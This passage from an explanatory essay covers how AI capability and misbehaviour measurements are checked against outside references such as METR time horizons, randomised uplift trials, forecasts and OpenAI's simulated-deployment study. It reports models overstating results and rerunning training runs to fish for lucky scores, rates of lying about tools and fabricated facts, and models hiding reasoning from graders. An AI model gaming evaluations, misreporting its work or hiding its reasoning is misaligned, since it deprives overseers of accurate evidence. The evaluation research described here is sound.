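where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as Epoch's, with the logarithm of h as the capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. The important difference is that the difficulty comes from timing people instead of from AI scores. Nobody can shift the whole scale without contradicting the measured times.

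Suppose h is two hours and b is 0.7. The model then succeeds at 81% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 19% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is about 17 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks near the horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

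### How METR times people

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, it counts as a two-hour task.

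These people are skilled but unfamiliar with the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a two-hour horizon on software is weak evidence of how a model would do on two hours of legal or managerial work.

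Using only successful attempts introduces another error. If ten people try a task and only the two fastest finish, the average reflects only their times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

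The doubling time, or how long it takes the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because a constant error cancels in comparisons between models, much as the outdated half-life cancels in radiocarbon dating. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that varies with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data.

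Comparisons with "human level" are less robust than the doubling time. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of METR's human testers. Its author later calculated that if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes.

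In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that a tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. Fithian's curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

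This flat stretch is like a plateau in the radiocarbon curve. Tasks that take people 3 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so a small change in a model's results can shift its horizon substantially. Fithian recommends publishing the horizons with plots of how well human time tracks AI difficulty, particularly as evaluators add longer tasks.

### Models that outlast the timed tasks

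In January 2026 METR increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected or removed some of the old ones, and re-estimated 14 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Old horizon, in minutes | New horizon, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

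The models had not changed. Most of the differences came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a small part from new testing software. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. A horizon depends on which tasks evaluators choose, even though it is expressed in minutes.

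The more serious problem was that METR had timed people on only five of the new set's 31 tasks that would take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The whole set also came from only about 80 families of similar tasks, as METR explained in a March 2026 note, so it provided less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks would.

By then the best models were near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR's February 2026 progress report described the task set as "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

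Estimated human times bring back the problem that misled radiocarbon scientists, who had one measurement and two unknowns. If a model completes a task estimated to take a person 40 hours, the model may be very capable, or a skilled person might have needed only 15 hours. We can't tell which from the model's result alone. We could find out by timing people on the task, but three successful attempts at a 40-hour task require about 120 hours of expert work, plus the time spent on failed attempts.

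METR uses more varied evidence to judge the newest models. In September 2026, it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and reported that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and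 that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The rapid growth is well supported, since many kinds of error have little effect on the doubling time. The figure of a week is less certain, because it depends much more on estimated human times than GPT-5's horizon of two or three hours did.

The update also covers open-ended work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful, although some newer models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The outside reference here is expert opinion instead of working time, so the results don't fit on the same scale.

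### Scales based on the human population

Romero and colleagues, who want to measure AI against the whole human population, define the difficulty of a question as

level = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would succeed and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that half of all people can answer has a level of 0.3, and one that only one person in a thousand can answer has a level of 3. Zero has a definite meaning on this scale, because everyone can answer a question at level 0. If researchers had measured p by testing people, the scale would be tied to something outside AI scores, and it could cover many more subjects than METR's tasks do.

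In practice, language models estimate p. The prompt contains the question, its answer, the success rate of a group that took the test, and descriptions of that group and of the world's population. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling and language, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as men or younger people, and asked the models to estimate the success rate of all test-takers. They used ICAR, a public collection of reasoning questions, and TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science.

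| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the models' estimates, in percentage points | 3 to 4 | 12 to 16 |
| Correlation between the estimates and the true rates | 0.92 to 0.98 | About 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Correlation between the subgroup's own rates and the true rates | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR the best estimates of question difficulty were more accurate than the subgroup's own results, which were off by about 7 points on average. On TIMSS the language models' estimates were less accurate than the subgroup's unadjusted results. Romero and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the variety of the questions and the differences between countries. They expect better models to close the gap, though the world's population is more varied than either sample.

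The check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict. If men made up half the sample, their results determined half of the answer. By contrast, the pupils who took TIMSS are a tiny and unusual part of the world's population, which includes many adults who never finished school.

Errors in p matter most for hard questions. If 1% of people could answer a question but the language model's estimate is 3%, the question's level comes out as about 1.5 instead of 2. Telling the strongest AI models apart requires questions at these high levels, and the human tests contain relatively few.

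A language model also assigns each question a level from 0 to 5 for abilities such as attention or knowledge, following a written guide. Romero and colleagues compared these levels with the estimated success rates to find the right base for each ability, which was about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. A base of 1 means that people find questions at level 5 about as easy as questions at level 1, so the comprehension levels don't track difficulty. Romero and colleagues conclude that the guide needs revising, but the language models' estimates of human success could also be wrong. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because both sets of numbers come from language models.

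Romero and colleagues answer the charge of circularity with an analogy. People could adopt the average human foot as a unit of length and then use it to measure individual feet. But they would first have to measure enough feet to find the average, and in Romero and colleagues' method a language model estimates the average.

The scale does not necessarily favour AI, because a model could be good at answering a question and bad at predicting how many people will fail it, or the reverse. But Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and found larger errors for more culturally distant groups. Models trained on similar text may share those biases, so agreement between them would not rule out a common error. Testing random samples of adults in countries missing from the data would show how large the errors are and replace some estimates with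 measurements.

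## Comparing capability scores with results in real work

Companies and regulators mostly use capability scores as a guide to what people could achieve with a model, such as working software, successful experiments or publishable research. Researchers can also measure those results directly. In a randomised trial, they randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, so that on average the groups differ only in their use of AI.

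Results from real work share few of a benchmark's faults. Memorised benchmark answers don't help a model fix a developer's new bug, and a lenient grader doesn't reduce the hours the developer spends on it. For most work outside mathematics, this makes real results the strongest candidate for a reference record, although it is difficult to get enough of them.

### How little three points can fix

A calibration curve for a benchmark would need many models, each with both a score and a measured result on the same kind of work. Suppose researchers have three (the figures are invented):

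| Model | Benchmark score | Success in real work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% |
| B | 60% | 25% |
| C | 80% | 45% |

A new model scores 95%. A straight line fitted to the three points predicts that it will succeed at 55% of real tasks, while a smooth curve through all three predicts 67%. The points lie so close to the line that the data can't rule out either fit. Refitting the line without model C lowers its prediction to 43%, and refitting it without model A raises it to 60%.

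The formal margin of error is far wider. Fitting a line's height and slope uses up two of the three points, leaving only one to show how much models scatter around it. The standard 95% range for the new model therefore extends 88 points on either side of the prediction, making it wider than the whole scale. With ten models spread over the same scores and scattered by the same amount, it would extend about 13 points on either side. Even then, the researchers would be assuming that the line stays straight between 80% and 95%, where they have no measurements. This kind of assumption is usually needed for the newest models because they tend to score above the last measured point.

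The main trials of AI don't yet provide even three points that can be plotted on the same graph, because some measure hours and others measure success rates. Participants could also often switch between models, so the results can't be matched to any one model's score.

### Developers with and without AI

In the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR tested AI tools from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

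Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise when AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial, but these developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

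Other trials had found that AI made programmers faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a complex company task in *How much does AI impact development speed?* and estimated that AI reduced their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned that the figure might not hold for other tools or later dates. The developers in METR's trial knew their projects very well, and those projects had strict standards for code, which left AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not conclude that AI was useless for other kinds of programming, or that later models would slow these developers down.

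METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to test whether the effect had changed. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time taken by 18% among the returning developers and by 4% among the new ones. The intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

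METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

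A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers hold back tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, or by 40%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial covers only six tasks, and AI cuts their total from 60 hours to 52, or by 13%. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI for this reason, but it can't tell from the trial by how much.

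METR expects the problem to get worse as AI improves, and measuring how developers work without AI requires some of them to agree to do so. A study can avoid this by comparing two models, with no group working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI. But the result does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, just as a floating chronology gives the number of years between two rings but not the calendar date of either.

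The size of an AI tool's effect also depends on where researchers measure it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. The same model could therefore have a large effect on coding time and a small one on the firm's output, and a benchmark calibrated against one would be wrong for the other.

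### Novices in a biology laboratory

A central question in safety testing is whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. By early 2025, scores on biology benchmarks suggested that it might. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the researchers who then studied the question in a laboratory.

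Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran that trial for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teachers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

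The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The planners had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, which would have made a difference much easier to detect.

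Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and participants with AI generally got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it does make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

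AI helps novices much more when the test consists of questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while those with only the internet scored 5.1%. Novices used the AI in both experiments, so poor prompting probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The participants' notebooks suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory, is too simple an explanation for the results, though many people accepted it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA task for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which required only analysis. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as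 having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed during the laboratory work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. These 29 may have been more capable than the rest, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than that figure suggests. Still, wrong advice from the models caused part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

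So the gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory had at least two causes, and one has been shrinking as models improve. Subtracting the 2025 gap from a current model's score would probably overcorrect it. The scores are also less useful than they were. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains come mostly from difficult tasks. If two models both get nearly everything right, we can't use their scores to predict which would help a novice more.

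A new trial would answer the question better, but trials are slow. This trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, during which AI companies launched four new frontier models. METR's post argues that money is less of an obstacle than the shortage of people who can run such trials, since one leading biology benchmark cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million. The post proposes a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. At one model per trial, collecting ten points for a curve would take about five years, and by then the first points would describe models that few people still used. Testing several models at once would be quicker, and adding a model is fairly cheap after recruitment. But each group has to be large when successes are rare. Four successes among 77 people is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from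 about 1% to 13%.

### Research results the models had not seen

Evaluators can avoid recruiting large groups by giving a model a research problem that people have already solved but whose solution it has never seen. The human result then serves as the reference. Epoch AI did this with a technique for training language models in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access, to invent a training method that would beat an existing one. The score was the share of the human method's gain that the model achieved:

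share = (model's method − starting method) / (human method − starting method)

For example, if the starting method scores 50 and the human method scores 70, a new method that scores 53 achieves 15% of the human method's gain. Zero means no improvement over the starting method and 100% means matching the human researchers, so both fixed points have a clear meaning outside AI scores.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain, but it made training much slower. With similar training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models' reports claimed more than this, and an evaluator who relied on them would have recorded two successes. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

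This kind of reference also goes out of date quickly. By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it based its method on a partial copy of the published technique, so Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory. It still didn't match the paper's result, which suggests that the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of. To test the ability to invent, evaluators now need other papers, and more than one, because a single paper's gain may be unusually easy or hard to reproduce.

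Many research questions can't be answered with a single number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers, and so knew the questions best, then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

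The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed ideas close to the authors' own but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They used less than half their budgets. When automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, they mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

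The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would remove that bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Bias among the graders matters little for results as poor as these, but it will matter more when agents produce work near the standard for acceptance. Evaluators could then mix in papers by outside researchers who had the same six days.

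Success on well-defined engineering tasks, which most benchmarks measure, was therefore a poor guide to success on the whole project. But two papers and one training technique are a very small sample, and all of them concern AI research.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts are easier to collect than trial results, and once the forecast date has passed, anyone can compare them with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes this comparison for 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own.

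| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

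Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests correcting their six-month forecasts to six to 18 months, which is how long the developments they predicted usually took.

That comparison is a calibration in the sense used for radiocarbon, but it calibrates the forecaster rather than the benchmarks. The first three rows compare a predicted score with the actual score. If every FrontierMath score were twice as high as it should be, Todd's forecast would still count as too low. Revenue is measured independently of the benchmarks, but it depends on prices and marketing as well as on what models can do. The misses also aren't independent of each other, because Todd traces several of them to a single doubt about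 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

A correction for forecasters may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory biology trial:

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
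| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The predictions are medians. This time the superforecasters were too high, although they were still the closest. Someone who had raised their forecasts because of Todd's record would have made this one worse. The groups were small, so their ranking is less certain than the fact that most people expected too much. The same forecasters later predicted a 7% success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial. A repeat would show whether they have now corrected too far.

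### When scores are too low a guide

Discounting high benchmark scores led people to underestimate AI in mathematics, although evidence from laboratories and software projects, including METR's merge study, gives good reason to discount them. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and producing new ideas. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. It also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, that September, although formal validation could take several years.

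One likely reason for the difference is that research mathematics resembles its benchmarks more closely than laboratory work resembles its own. A model can work on a proof from start to finish, and others can check every step, but in the laboratory a novice has to understand the model's advice and carry it out by hand.

Trials can also underestimate what a model can do. The laboratory trial measured the models together with the people using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. People may learn to use the same model better after a trial ends, and other companies may build tools around it. A low result therefore shows only what those participants achieved with the model in those weeks.

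AI scores would therefore need separate corrections for coding, laboratory work and mathematics, much as radiocarbon dates need separate calibration curves for land and sea samples. So far, nobody has enough trials in any of these fields to draw a curve.

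## Checking predicted rates of AI misbehaviour against deployment

Trials are slow, and they measure what people achieve with a model. The reference record for how often a model misbehaves is much larger, because the developer can examine what the model did in real conversations after release. The developer can therefore predict a rate before release and later check how far off it was.

### Replaying real conversations

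OpenAI tested this approach on its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Suppose a company is about to replace model Y with model X.

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including Y's reply.
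2. X writes a new reply to each of these openings.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. AI graders check every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour. The researchers record the rates as predictions and freeze the graders' instructions.
5. After X's release, the same graders check real conversations with X, and the researchers compare the rates.

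The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The 20 categories included disallowed content, such as harassment, and deceptive behaviour, such as telling users that the model is working in the background when it isn't. All were rare, with rates in GPT-5.4's real conversations ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

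For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their predictions in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. The model was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, so the main results are a blind test, though not strictly a forecast.

### How good the predictions were

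Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two methods that need fewer resources. One assumes every rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This set covers only disallowed content.

Where a rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of the same 13 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on that test. Counting a tie as half right would raise its score to 65%, still well below the simulation's. Over all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time.

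The predicted rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and category. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets this broad pattern right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

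The simulation did no better overall than the assumption of unchanged rates. It was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories. It was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't choose the better method for each category.

The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting GPT-5.4's rates is also fairly weak evidence. Chance alone would produce one as large about 5% of the time, or 13% for the predictions made before release. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation.

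These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Predicted rate, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the assumption of unchanged rates would have missed. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

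### Where the errors came from

A prediction can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the product runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between that result and the real rate must come from the simulated conditions. The difference between that result and the original prediction comes from the change in openings.

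Suppose the prediction is 10 per 100,000, the rerun on the new openings gives 15, and the real rate is 60. The openings account for a factor of 1.5 and the conditions for a factor of 4, which multiply to the full error of 6. The errors can also cancel. If the rerun gives 5 and the real rate is 10, the prediction matches the real rate even though the openings and the conditions each cause an error of a factor of 2.

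The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test conditions and deployment. Without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will write.

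They also think that part of the error is a fixed bias. If so, calibration might remove it, because GPT-5.2 had both a simulated rate and a known real one. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0, a ratio of about 1.5. Multiplying GPT-5.4's prediction by this ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real 63.4. For sexual content, though, the same method lowers the prediction from 92 to 81, further from the real 110. In the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures for both models, the correction improves four predictions and leaves the other five about the same or worse. One earlier model isn't enough to tell a stable bias from chance, but several more releases might be.

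Rates changed from week to week even for the same model, partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models. In a typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might improve the predictions.

Simulation is harder for agents because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other things that change. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, an AI model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. A second model, the judge, then tried to tell a real continuation of a session from a simulated one. At first the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. But both the simulator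 and the judge were GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked the same details that the simulator got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another use of the method on internal coding sessions.

### The same graders on both sides

In the main study, the same AI graders produced both the predicted and the observed rates. If they catch only half of all cases, both rates might be 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 20. The prediction would look perfect because the same error affects both figures, as happens when two radiocarbon laboratories make the same false assumption about the atmosphere.

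False alarms can distort the reported rate more when misbehaviour is this rare. A grader that wrongly flags one innocent reply in 10,000 reports 10 cases per 100,000 even if the model never misbehaves. False alarms also make increases look proportionally smaller. If the true rate doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the reported rate rises from 15 to 20, or by only a third.

The graders' accuracy may also differ between models. Several categories depend on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model's statement is untrue. If a new model stops writing down these doubts, the measured rate will fall both in the simulation and after release, even if users get as many false statements as before. A model that hid its aims could make both measurements too low in the same way. Williams and colleagues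 acknowledge that their method depends on accurate graders and readable reasoning, and they used graders that OpenAI had already validated for other purposes.

The study therefore shows how well a simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. This helps a developer decide whether a release is likely to make a measured problem worse, but finding the problem's true rate requires evidence independent of the graders.

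Human labels could provide it through the correction used for other automated graders, although rare events require many labels. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 replies will probably contain no cases. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading only the replies that the graders flagged, but missed cases are much harder to find. If the graders miss 10 cases per 100,000 replies, reviewers have to read about 10,000 unflagged replies to find each one. They can reduce the work by reading more of the replies that look suspicious for another reason, such as a flag from a different company's model. They still need a random sample of the rest, and have to weight each result by the inverse of that reply's chance of being selected.

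Users and graders miss different cases. A user may know that a promised file never arrived or that a quoted source does not exist, which the conversation alone may not show. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 cases found by the graders and 40 reported by users, with 20 on both lists. The graders caught half of the users' cases. If they also caught half of all the others, there were about 200 cases in total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way, from how many marked animals they catch again.

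The estimate will be too low if graders and users both notice mainly the most blatant cases. User reports would help less with deception and disallowed content than with some other categories, because users can't report a deception they never discover, and someone who asked for disallowed content has little reason to report getting it.

Outside auditors could use their own graders, but they can't see OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Auditors can therefore use WildChat to make a rough independent prediction, but to check it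 they would still need OpenAI to share conversations from deployment or the rates measured in them.

### When no cases appear

Suppose a developer checks N conversations and finds no cases of some misbehaviour. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^N

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/N for a 95% range, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a million conversations without a case, the true rate could still be three per million. On a service with 100 million daily conversations, that would be 300 cases a day.

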